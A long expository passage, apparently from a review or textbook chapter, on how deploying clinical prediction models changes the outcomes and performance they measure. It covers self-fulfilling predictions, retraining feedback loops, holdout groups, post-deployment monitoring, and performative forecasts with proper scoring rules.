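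Some published studies of alerts have the same weakness. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,906 hospital admissions in which software raised an alert. It compares patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the first group (1.06 percent against 2.07 percent). However, staff chose which patients to reassess or treat, and the study could adjust only for what was in the records.

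The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* criticizes a sepsis study that compared prompt with slow responses to alerts, because staff may respond faster to patients who look more obviously ill, or on better-staffed shifts. The first would make the alert look worse than it is and the second would make it look better, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

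### Retraining on the predictor's own success

Boeken and colleagues illustrate their method with a three-round simulation. Each patient has one input, X, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a risk of σ(X − 1/2) without treatment, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 1/2, and treatment reduces the risk to 0.

| Round | Predictor | Who gets treatment | Reported average of Y | Average from the printed equation |
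|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Nobody | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Trained on round 1 | Patients with X above 1/2 | 1/33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Retrained on round 2 | Nobody | 1/2 | 0.50 |

In round 2, the patients with high X do well because they get treatment. If a developer simply retrains the predictor on these records, the new predictor rates those patients as safe. Its predicted risk is never above 1/2, so doctors stop treating anyone and the bad outcomes return. The baseline predictor would avoid this because it estimates the risk with the software off.

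The reported figure for round 2 doesn't match the equation. Half of all patients have X below 1/2. They get no treatment, and their risk runs from 38 to 50 percent, so the average risk across all patients must be about 0.22, not 1/33 (about 0.03). The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, and Boeken and colleagues repeat the figure on a conference poster. A risk curve about 23 times as steep would give 1/33, so the simulation may have used a different curve from the printed one. With the printed equation, the deployment effect is −0.28 instead of the reported −0.47, and the retraining effect is 0.28 instead of 0.47, so retraining still does harm.

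A more serious problem is a lack of overlap. The formula works only if every combination of X and W that occurs in the new setting also occurred in the old one. Boeken and colleagues state this condition in their theorem, but their simulation doesn't meet it. Nobody gets treatment in round 1, so the records from that round can't show whether treatment works. The records would look the same if treatment did nothing, in which case the deployment effect would be zero. Boeken and colleagues don't say what other information they used to get their estimate of −0.47.

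Overlap fails for the later estimates too. In round 2, everyone with X above 1/2 gets treatment and nobody else does. Both the retraining effect and the baseline predictor depend on how patients with X above 1/2 would do without treatment, but the data contain no untreated patients in that range. The regression can only extrapolate from the curve it fitted to patients below 1/2. That works in the simulation, where a single logistic curve covers everyone, but a hospital couldn't check whether the same is true of its patients. So the simulation shows how retraining can go wrong, but it is poor evidence that repeated regression can correct the problem. Doctors sometimes override software, which would supply some untreated patients above 1/2, though their reasons for overriding it may be another hidden cause.

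### Do doctors do what they say?

The method also assumes that doctors would do what they say they intend to do. *What are health professionals’ intentions toward using research and products of research*, a systematic review, found nine studies that compared intentions with behaviour. The correlations were fairly strong for simple precautions, such as nurses wearing gloves (0.47 and 0.69 in two studies) and following hand hygiene guidelines (0.63 in one). The correlation was only 0.13 for using clinical guidelines in general, which seems closer to acting on an alert than putting on gloves does. Seven of the nine studies relied on self-reported behaviour, which probably inflates the correlations.

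*When impact trials are not feasible* (Janse, Stel and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey in which 60 Dutch kidney specialists decided whether to accept donor kidneys in six hypothetical cases, with and without a predicted risk. Seeing the prediction changed how many kidneys they accepted. Janse and colleagues caution that the doctors might act differently with real patients. Boeken and colleagues' design uses real patients, but the doctor who sees the prediction knows that their answer won't affect anyone's care.

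That may make the answer careless. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) discusses a similar problem in trials where an algorithm chooses the treatment. People who can't enforce their own choice have little reason to think about it, and their answers may become less reliable if the algorithm keeps overruling them. The reverse design is better in this respect because the doctor who writes the plan also treats the patient. But doctors who know they are about to see the software's output may not put much effort into the plan. After a year of using the alert, they may also have learned from it, so their plans would no longer show what they would have done if the hospital had never deployed it.

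Before deployment, the difficulty is that doctors have not yet worked with the alert. They can say how they would respond to the first alert, but not how they would respond after months of false alarms.

Even when a clinician sincerely intends to treat a patient, the treatment may not happen, for example because the patient refuses or the ward is short of staff. Yang and colleagues therefore separate intended treatment from received treatment. Suppose doctors in the earlier example intend to treat 90 percent of patients, but only 80 percent of those patients get the treatment. Then 72 percent of all patients are treated, and the risk with the software on is 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.212. The deployment effect shrinks from −0.24 to about −0.17.

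Which patients get treatment also matters. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a predictor recommends treatment for everyone in two groups of equal size. Treatment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in one group and has no effect in the other. If doctors follow the recommendation for 90 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, the average risk is four points lower than if they do the reverse. The overall rate is 70 percent in both cases, so a survey that reported only that rate would not show the difference.

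Researchers sometimes skip the survey and assume that doctors would do exactly what the predictor recommends. Janse and colleagues cite a comparison of a kidney failure risk score with British guidelines on when to refer patients to a specialist. Among 39,476 patients, a rule based on the score would have dropped 2,386 referrals that the guidelines called for and added 3,483 that they did not. These numbers measure how far the two rules differ, but doctors don't follow either perfectly. Yang and colleagues mention a study of a score for patients with chest pain, in which the projected outcomes and costs depended on how often doctors followed the score.

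### Comparing before and after

A hospital with outcomes from both before and after deployment can compare the two periods directly, without asking about intentions. Under Boeken and colleagues' model, the difference is the deployment effect. But the model assumes that nothing else affecting patients changed along with D, and this assumption usually fails over several years.

Honeyford and colleagues studied four NHS trusts, each of which runs several hospitals, using records from 2010 to 2020. Three trusts introduced a sepsis screening tool, and the fourth introduced electronic records without one. They fitted the trend in deaths before each change and extended it forward to estimate what would have happened without it. They selected patients by diagnosis codes for serious bacterial infections rather than sepsis, because a screening tool can change how often staff record sepsis.

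In all three trusts that deployed a tool, the odds of death within 30 days were 5 to 12 percent lower after deployment. Adjusting for existing trends and for differences between patients removed most of the evidence of a benefit.

| Trust | What it introduced | Odds ratio for death, adjusted (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paper screening tool | 0.93 (0.82 to 1.05) |
| B | Digital alert | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05) |
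| C | Digital alert | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.91) |
| D | Electronic records only | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.61) |

Trust C's result is encouraging, but Trust D's casts doubt on it. The odds of death at Trust D rose by 27 percent when its hospitals introduced electronic records. The new system may have caused the rise, or something else may have changed at about the same time. If other changes can produce a rise that large, they could also have produced the fall at Trust C.

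*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compares 164,761 admissions from before and after three South Korean hospitals introduced software that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs. After adjustment, the rate of death in hospital was 15 percent lower with the software, and 22 percent lower among patients with sepsis. The main analysis did not adjust for calendar year, because the hospitals had all introduced the software within a fairly short period. Any general improvement in care would therefore count as a benefit of the software. A comparison of matched patients from the same hospital and year also found a lower death rate with the software (rate ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.57 to 0.89), which is somewhat reassuring.

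There is less evidence that the software changed what staff did. After an alert, patients moved to stronger antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner on average and received critical care 16.3 hours sooner, but both differences could be due to chance. If the software saves lives by changing treatment, a large enough study should find a clear change in treatment. Four of the nine authors work for the company that makes the software.

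Research on sepsis care pathways, which are standard treatment plans and not predictors, gives another reason for caution. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis* pooled fifteen studies and found that deaths in hospital fell from 10.2 to 7.8 percent after hospitals introduced a pathway. The fall came mainly from retrospective studies. The prospective studies, including the one randomized trial, found no reduction. The reviewers think the likely reasons are that sepsis care was improving anyway and that researchers identified patients differently before and after the pathway was introduced.

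Janse and colleagues suggest also tracking an outcome that the predictor shouldn't affect but that other changes over time would. If deaths from sepsis fall after deployment and deaths from stomach bleeding fall just as much, the alert is probably not the reason. A hospital can also check whether deaths rise again when it turns the software off, since a general improvement in care would not reverse at that moment. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* analyzes deaths before, during and after a hospital used a predictor for surgical patients. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, partly because they had to reconstruct the predictor's earlier outputs.

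A regression discontinuity design compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold during the same period, so it avoids differences between time periods. But software may score a patient dozens of times during a stay, and the analyst must choose which score to use. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines the use of each patient's highest score. This correctly identifies who had an alert, but the highest score may have been recorded after an earlier alert changed the patient's care. With a threshold of 7, for example, a patient might reach 7.1, get antibiotics because of the alert and improve. Without the alert, the same patient might have reached 9. Patients with a highest score just above 7 therefore include some who would have scored much higher without an alert, while those just below 7 levelled off without one, so the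 two groups are not alike.

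## When deployment changes the measured performance

Suppose a hospital measures the performance of a sepsis alert after using it for a year. The developers trained the alert to predict septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. If nurses treat the patients it flags, and some of them recover without going into shock, each recovery counts as a false alarm. The measured performance then depends partly on what the nurses did.

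Chen and Oberst's equation M = f_M(Π) makes performance depend on the predictor alone, so it cannot represent an effect of deployment on measured performance. The equation is correct for the performance they mean, which the developer calculates on held-out records before the alert goes live. It is wrong for performance that a hospital measures afterwards, if staff can change the outcome that serves as the label.

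### Two places for performance in the graph

The two cases have different graphs:

- Measured before deployment: Π → M → Y
- Measured after deployment: Π → R → A → Y → M

In the first, performance affects outcomes through the trust that staff place in the alert. In the second, outcomes affect performance. Both can be true of the same hospital, but drawing them together gives Y → M → Y, a loop that no acyclic graph can contain. The loop appears only because one letter stands for performance at different times. Numbering the months removes it:

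- R_t = Π(X_t)
- A_t = f_A(X_t, R_t, M_{t−1}, ε_{A,t})
- Y_t = f_Y(X_t, A_t, ε_{Y,t})
- M_t = the performance calculated from the outputs and outcomes of all patients in month t

M_0 is the developer's performance figure from held-out records. The arrows now run M_0 → A_1 → Y_1 → M_1 → A_2 and so on, and none goes back in time. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar graph, with a variable for influences on the doctor other than the patient, such as the predictor's recent performance.

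Two hospitals with the same predictor can have the same M_0 but very different values of M_1, because their staff respond to it differently. A developer also can't calculate M_1 for a new predictor without deploying it. Chen and Oberst's bounds require a performance figure for a predictor that hasn't been deployed, so they have to use a figure like M_0.

### A harmful predictor with a rising AUROC

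*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when a predictor can harm patients without its AUROC falling. It starts from the earlier example of radiotherapy and fast-growing tumours. A hospital that used to treat everyone stops treating patients with a poor forecast, to spare them the side effects. The following figures are invented.

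| Tumour | Patients | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when only slow tumours are treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 500 | 250 | 100 |
| Slow-growing | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| All | 1,000 | 650 | 500 |

An appendix to the 2023 preprint of the same paper shows that the AUROC of a predictor with only two outputs is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had a good forecast, and specificity is the share of non-survivors who had a poor one.

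- Before deployment: (400/650 + 250/350)/2 = 0.66
- After deployment: (400/500 + 400/500)/2 = 0.80

After deployment, survival falls from 65 to 50 percent, but the predictor's measured performance improves. Its use harms the patients it predicted would die, which brings outcomes closer to its predictions.

The formal result covers a simple setting in which the predictor uses one binary input, which divides patients into two groups. Before deployment, doctors treat either everybody or nobody. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a predictor self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if either group has worse outcomes than before. They prove that if the predicted outcome is a good one, such as survival, and treatment never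 makes it less likely for either group, then the predictor is always self-fulfilling, regardless of how accurate it was on pre-deployment data.

Deployment causes harm as long as the treatment worked for the group that lost it. In the radiotherapy example, the treatment does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so the hospital treats only the patients who cannot benefit. But the 150 extra deaths would occur even if radiotherapy helped both groups equally.

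In this setting only one group's treatment changes, so the AUROC rises when the two groups' outcomes become more different and falls when they become more similar. Either result can be good or bad, depending on which group's outcomes changed.

| Whom doctors treat after deployment | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |
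| Patients with a good forecast | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The researchers also calculated the AUROC before and after deployment for a range of hypothetical treatment effects. Some predictors were harmful and self-fulfilling even when the effects were not extreme, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They suggest using the table only to review predictors that were already deployed without a proper evaluation. Even this use will often be hard to justify, because few hospitals treat either every patient or none.

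### A useful alert with a falling AUROC

The last row of the table includes the case people usually hope for with a sepsis alert. Nobody received the extra treatment before the alert, high-risk patients receive it now, and the AUROC falls because the treatment works. Suppose an alert flags 200 of every 1,000 patients. It runs silently at first, and then staff start seeing it and treat most of the flagged patients early.

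| | Silent alert | Visible alert |
|---|---|---|
| Septic shock among 200 flagged patients | 100 | 20 |
| Septic shock among 800 other patients | 40 | 40 |
| Precision | 50% | 10% |
| Share of shock cases that the alert flagged | 71% | 33% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The alert prevents 80 cases of septic shock per thousand patients. Anyone who looked only at its performance would see nine false alarms in every ten alerts and two-thirds of cases missed, and might well switch it off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a predictor beneficial but self-defeating. They suggest that this effect could partly explain poor results after deployment, such as those in the outside validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. Such results could also mean that the predictor is bad, and the performance figures alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

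On the held-out records, half of the alerts were right, but on the ward the nurses see septic shock follow only one in ten. If they judge the alert by what they see, they may lose trust in it because they have been acting on it. Chen and Oberst's M would then be the wrong measure of trust, even though it is the only one available before deployment.

### What calibration adds

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent chance of shock should go into shock. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a predictor was calibrated on the old records and doctors now treat the two groups differently, it stays calibrated only if each group's treatment is unchanged or has no effect on the outcome.

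Calibration detects what the AUROC misses. In the radiotherapy example, patients with fast-growing tumours have a predicted survival rate of 50 percent, but only 20 percent survive. For the alert, the predicted risk of shock is 50 percent, but the observed rate is 10 percent. The direction of the gap also distinguishes the harmful predictor from the useful one. However, a calibrated forecast is the outcome rate from the old records, so comparing it with new outcomes is another before-and-after comparison. A general improvement in care can distort it.

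A predictor that is calibrated both before and after deployment can still be useful for treatment decisions when the aim is to stop a treatment that doesn't work, so the researchers go too far in concluding that it is not useful. If the hospital withheld radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would not change and the predictor would stay calibrated, but 500 patients would avoid the side effects.

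The proof also depends on having only two groups, each with its own forecast. With more groups, two could share a forecast of 50 percent, and deployment could raise survival to 60 percent in one and lower it to 40 percent in the other. If those two groups are the same size, the predictor stays perfectly calibrated even though deploying it helps one group and harms the other.

### Updating a predictor on its own effects

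Developers often respond to a fall in performance by retraining. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain why that can make things worse. Before anyone deploys a predictor, the graph has a single route from inputs to outcome, X → Y. Deployment opens a second one, X → R → Y, because doctors act on the output. A developer who fits the first predictor, π_0, estimates E[Y | X]. One who fits its replacement to later records estimates

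E[Y | X, do(Π = π_0)],

which is the risk for patients whose doctors are using π_0. The new predictor is right about those patients. But installing it means removing π_0, and the doctors then stop doing what made its estimates right.

Liley and colleagues label each variable with the version of the predictor and one of two moments during that version's use. The software computes the risk at the first moment, doctors may then act, and the outcome follows at the second. The problem comes from pairing inputs from the first moment with outcomes from the second, without recording what happened in between.

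One of their examples is a drug that raises the risk of an emergency admission. Suppose the risk is 30 percent for patients who take the drug and 10 percent for those who don't.

1. The first predictor gives patients on the drug a risk of 30 percent. Doctors take three-quarters of them off it, so the observed admission rate is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 percent.
2. The developer refits the predictor. The records list all of these patients as taking the drug, because they were when the software ran, so the new predictor gives a risk of 15 percent.
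3. Doctors find 15 percent less alarming and take only a quarter of the next patients off the drug. The admission rate is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25 percent, ten points more than the predictor says.

If the share of patients taken off the drug rises steadily with the predicted risk, the next three versions give 25, 18 and 23 percent. Liley and colleagues prove that such a sequence may settle on one value or end up alternating between two indefinitely. Even when it settles, the resulting predictor is generally not the one that would prevent the most admissions for a given amount of intervention. They assume that each version meets new patients, who take the drug as often as earlier patients did. This assumption suits a hospital with a steady stream of admissions, but not a clinic that sees the same people every year.

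They also show that observed performance can be worse with a better fitting method, so a hospital might reject an improved predictor. Boeken and colleagues' three-round simulation, in which retraining undid the benefit of treatment, is a more extreme case of the same problem.

Refitting underestimates risk when doctors respond to a prediction by lowering the risk, and overestimates it when they respond by withholding a useful treatment. In the radiotherapy example, a refitted predictor would put survival with a fast-growing tumour at 20 percent instead of 50, which would make withholding treatment look even more justified. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival, which could rule out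 people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology later improved enough to save these patients, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them would have received the treatment.

The records would be just as uninformative if ECMO really were futile for these patients. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* therefore counts a prediction as self-fulfilling if it changes the outcome or only how the outcome comes about, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. In both cases, the doctors can't learn whether they were right.

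### Recording what doctors did

Liley and colleagues suggest several solutions. One is to record the patient's situation again after the doctor has acted. In the drug example, the records would then show a risk of 30 percent for patients who stayed on the drug and 10 percent for those who came off it, and the refitted predictor would estimate the drug's danger correctly. This method requires extra data collection and still relies on conditional ignorability.

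Another option is to keep the predictor fixed, specify exactly what doctors should do for each output, and adjust those instructions as results come in. The hospital then knows how doctors responded to the predictions, but the whole procedure may fall under medical device rules.

### A group without the predictor

The simplest remedy is to hold out a randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors never see the predictor's output. Their outcomes show the risk without the predictor, which developers need for refitting. But these patients lose whatever benefit the predictor brings. In the septic shock example, holding out 500 of 10,000 patients would mean about 40 extra cases of shock. The software would have flagged about 100 of the 500, enough to estimate its precision to within about ten percentage points.

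A larger holdout group gives a more reliable update but deprives more people of the predictor. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, study this trade-off, give methods for finding the best size, and try them on a risk score for pre-eclampsia. They prove that if the size is well chosen, the total cost grows no faster than N^(2/3) for a population of N. At that rate, eight times as many patients would mean only about four times the total cost, so a holdout group is much easier to justify for a national risk score than for a single hospital's. They also argue that, in general, no alternative can compete with a holdout group.

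*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a systematic review, notes that ethical, regulatory, clinical or operational concerns may restrict the use of held-out groups.

### Monitoring that follows the causal graph

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study which found that only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that FDA and European guidance on monitoring focuses on predictive performance, which would not detect the problem in the radiotherapy example.

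If ordinary performance figures mix the predictor's quality with the staff's response, a monitor has to separate them. Feng and colleagues consider a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmission, where doctors can book follow-up appointments for high-risk patients. They define performance by potential outcomes. One such measure takes the patients the model would flag as likely to be readmitted without an appointment, and is the proportion who would be readmitted if none of them had one. The observed proportion is too low if doctors book appointments for the patients at highest risk.

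The septic shock example shows how to correct the measured precision. Suppose staff treated 160 of the 200 flagged patients in time and none of them went into shock, while 20 of the other 40 did. If those 40 were a random sample of the flagged patients, each can represent five flagged patients, which gives 100 cases in 200 and restores the original precision of 50 percent.

The estimate becomes less reliable as staff come to trust the alerts. If they treated 196 of the 200 flagged patients, each of the four untreated patients would represent 50 patients, and a single case of shock among the four would move the estimate by 25 percentage points. Overlap between treated and untreated patients is therefore hardest to find for the alerts that staff trust most.

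Feng and colleagues compare six monitoring designs, one for each combination of three things to check and two sources of data. Each design keeps a running total of how far results fall short of a standard and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

| What the monitor checks | Needs when chance decides treatment | Needs when doctors decide treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of correct predictions | Overlap | Overlap, conditional ignorability, a preliminary study of who gets treatment |
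| The same share in each subgroup | Overlap | Overlap, conditional ignorability, a preliminary study of who gets treatment |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup | Neither | Conditional ignorability |

The monitoring designs were tested in 12 simulated settings in which the predictor suddenly became less accurate. A naive monitor that ignored the doctors' response detected the decline fastest when accuracy fell for all patients, but only because the performance it measured had already dropped when the software went live. In other settings it was one of the slowest. Among the sound designs, checking for extreme risks consistently had the best chance of detecting the decline. Doctors left to themselves gave most patients no appointment, so randomizing treatment sped up detection when the decline affected patients with appointments and slowed it down when the decline affected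 those without.

For this example, the researchers favour checking for extreme risks in ordinary records, which requires no randomization or preliminary study. But an alarm is then harder to interpret, because the predictor may have got worse or may never have been well calibrated for some small group.

A hospital could also monitor only the patients who had standard care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this works in two situations, provided the monitor compares patients with the same predicted risk. Either doctors' choices are unrelated to the outcome once we know the prediction, or the gap in risk between untreated patients and the whole group stays constant over time. Suppose that patients with a predicted risk of 40 percent really have that risk, but doctors pick out the sickest for treatment, so only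 30 percent of the untreated ones go into shock. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 40 percent and the gap is still ten points, the risk for the whole group must have risen to 50 percent.

The gap may change, though. If doctors came to trust the alert and stopped using their own judgement, the untreated patients would no longer be healthier than the rest, and their rate would rise to 40 percent with no change in the predictor. Other researchers found that doctors' use of TREWS, the sepsis alert that serves as the paper's motivating example, depended on their earlier experience with it.

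The 2022 paper also warns against using the same outcomes to update and monitor a predictor. In a graph indexed by time, an arrow from last month's outcomes to this month's predictor makes the predictor a collider, and conditioning on its output can create false dependence between patients. Developers can avoid this by reserving some patients for monitoring. In records of nausea after surgery, the monitor raised an alarm about a fixed predictor during the Covid pandemic, while a continually retrained one stayed calibrated.

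Some later work tries to recover the usual performance figures directly. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* separates the predictor's effect on treatment from the treatment's effect on the outcome. In simulations, this recovered the true sensitivity, precision and AUROC, even when the observed values were badly wrong. In one of its scenarios, a hospital introduces a new blood test at the same time as the alert, and both prompt the same treatment. According to the scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, Kim and others (2025) found that monitoring that accounts for feedback could prevent harmful retraining.

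Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster trial to find out whether patients benefit. In *From algorithms to action*, they explain that such a trial can show whether access to the predictor helped, but can't directly check a predicted risk under a particular treatment, because doctors in both arms still choose whom to treat. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that existing guidance covers monitoring and trials separately and doesn't say which warning signs should lead to a new trial.

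### When performance can be a fixed cause

These corrections are unnecessary if the predictor's output cannot affect the label, as Zhang and colleagues assume for diagnoses such as pneumonia. The graph then has no directed path from R to Z, so the doctors' response cannot change whether a prediction was correct. Chen and Oberst's label, the onset of disease within the next hour, is an intermediate case because doctors have little time after an alert to prevent the onset. A longer window would give them more time.

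The output must also not affect who gets a label. Feng and colleagues cite verification bias, an old problem in medical testing in which a test result influences whether the patient has the definitive examination. Suppose software flags 100 of 1,000 scans and catches 40 of the 50 cancers. Doctors biopsy every flagged patient but only a tenth of the others, which finds one of the ten missed cancers. The software appears to catch 40 of 41 cancers, or 98 percent, when it actually catches 80 percent. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging predictor's output. If the radiologists saw that output before they wrote their reports, some of the agreement would reflect their trust in it.

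Performance depends on the patients even when the labels are perfect. If cancer became half as common, the precision of the same software would fall from 40 to about 25 percent. M = f_M(Π) therefore holds only if the developer calculates every predictor's performance on the same set of records.

When staff can change the label, performance must be measured on records from patients whose doctors didn't see any predictions. Suppose a developer measures the old sepsis alert on records from before deployment and a new version on records from afterwards. Even if the two alerts were identical, the old one would have a measured precision of 50 percent and the new one 10 percent. Chen and Oberst's method would then give survival under the old alert only as an upper limit on survival under the new one, although the two would be equal. The developer can avoid this by running every version on records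 from the original trial's control arm, where no alert influenced the outcomes.

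## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A developer can test a sepsis alert on records from patients whose doctors never saw it, but an epidemiologist advising a government can't test a forecast this way, because it has to be correct for a country that has already heard it. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and sometimes no performative prediction can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example based on the Covid pandemic. R is the forecast probability of many infections, A is whether officials impose social distancing, and Y is whether many infections follow.

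- A = 1 if R > 1/2, and A = 0 otherwise
- Y = 1 − A

A correct forecast R of the probability of many infections (Y = 1) would satisfy R = P(Y = 1 | do(R)). If R is above 1/2, officials impose distancing and the probability is 0. If R is 1/2 or less, they do nothing and the probability is 1. Every possible forecast is therefore off by at least 1/2.

### The circle is outside the graph

The graph of this example is R → A → Y, a chain with no loop. For any R, the equations give one value for A and one for Y. The circularity comes from the forecaster, who wants to choose an R that matches the Y it leads to. This is a condition on the choice of R, not a structural equation, and it can be impossible to meet even though nothing is wrong with the model.

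An analyst could instead write the aim into the model as a third equation, R = Y. The graph then has a true cycle, R → A → Y → R, and the three equations have no solution. Other cyclic models have more than one solution. Suppose R is the forecast probability that a bank fails, depositors withdraw their money if R is above 1/2, and the bank fails if they do. With R = Y added, the equations hold when all three variables are 0 and also when all three are 1, and the model doesn't determine which will happen.

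Neither problem can arise in an acyclic model, because we can always calculate each variable from its causes in order. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* shows that cycles can also break other rules used so far. Blocked paths no longer guarantee independence, and we can't always delete a hidden variable. These are good reasons to keep the forecaster's aim out of the equations. Numbering the months also avoids the cycle, but the forecasts can still be wrong. If each forecast repeats the previous month's outcome, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 and all are wrong.

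### When a correct forecast exists

Long before machine learning, social scientists argued about whether forecasts can be accurate when people react to them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public can react in ways that defeat them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that correct forecasts can exist.

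The distancing example has no correct forecast because the officials' response jumps at 1/2. If the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, there is always at least one. Suppose all patients in some group get the same forecast R of septic shock, and doctors treat a share R of them. The risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it, so

P(Y = 1 | do(R)) = 0.5 − 0.4R.

This equals R when R = 0.5/1.4, or about 36 percent. Doctors who hear that figure treat 36 percent of the patients, and 36 percent of all patients go into shock. The forecast is correct, but that doesn't make it a good one to give. A forecast of 100 percent would be badly wrong, but doctors would treat everybody and only 10 percent would go into shock.

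Perdomo shows that randomizing the forecast can overcome even a jump, in the weaker sense that forecasts match outcomes on average. In the distancing example, many infections always follow a forecast of 50 percent and never follow a forecast of 51 percent. If a forecaster picks between the two at random, announcing 50 percent slightly more often, the average forecast and the average outcome are both about 50.5 percent.

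In general, Perdomo requires that

|E[c(X, R)(Y − R)]| ≤ ε

for every test c in some collection. A test might pick out older patients, for example, or give more weight to high forecasts. The forecaster doesn't need to know how people respond. Existing algorithms publish a forecasting rule, observe the outcomes, adjust the rule and repeat, and they keep these errors small even against an opponent who chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. The public is at worst such an opponent. After n rounds, the finished predictor picks one of the n rules at random for each person, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

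This qualifies the impossibility result without overturning it. Each announcement of 50 or 51 percent is still off by about 50 percentage points. Anyone who compared the outcomes after each of the two forecasts would see the error immediately, but a test that treats nearby forecasts almost alike would not detect it.

### Forecasting what each action would lead to

Boeken and colleagues propose that the epidemiologist forecast Y given A, stating the probability of many infections without distancing, R_0, and with distancing, R_1. In the example, the correct values are R_0 = 1 and R_1 = 0. If officials choose the action with the lower forecast, they impose distancing, few infections follow, and the forecast is still correct. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

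The method works because A blocks the path R → A → Y. Given A, the outcome is independent of the forecast, so P(Y | A) stays the same whatever the forecaster says. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant. They prove that, if we know only the causal graph, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when A d-separates R from Y. The graph might have another route from R to Y, for example if people hear the forecast and stay at home without any order from officials. In that case, at least one model that fits the graph has no correct forecast, though others may have one.

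A hidden common cause of A and Y can also make the target depend on the forecast, because A is then a collider. In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, a forecast that 37 percent of treated patients get worse would be right only until doctors saw the predictor's output and began to treat more of the mild cases.

Another way to avoid this problem is to forecast only the near future. Boeken and colleagues mention a Covid forecasting project in Germany and Poland that kept to short horizons, over which new public health measures would have little effect.

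### Scoring a forecaster who can influence the decision

Some conditional forecasts can never be checked. For example, if officials always impose distancing, nobody learns whether R_0 was right. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish forecasts that are correct for the actions people actually take from those that are correct for every action.

The difference matters if somebody rewards the forecaster for accuracy. A scoring rule determines the reward from the forecast R and the outcome Y, and it is proper if honest forecasts earn the highest reward on average. The Brier score, −(R − Y)², is a standard example and is proper when the forecast can't affect the outcome.

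Boeken and colleagues adapt an older example to show how the Brier score fails when the forecast affects the outcome. In a hospital version of the example, 50 percent of patients survive with treatment A and 25 percent with treatment B, and the hospital uses whichever treatment has the higher forecast survival rate.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Treatment used | Patients who survive | Average score |
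|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | 50% | −0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | 25% | −0.19 |

The forecaster gets a better score by lying, because survival with B is easier to predict. The lie halves the number of survivors, and the records can't be used to detect it because nobody gets treatment A. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on how forecasts influence decisions, ordinary scoring rules such as this one can fail even when the target is forecast-invariant. Choosing some actions at random doesn't always fix the problem. In one of their examples, a third of decisions are random and the forecaster still gets a better score by giving false figures for both actions. That example needs a rather contrived decision rule, but the theorem shows that we can't trust a scoring rule until we know how the forecasts influence decisions.

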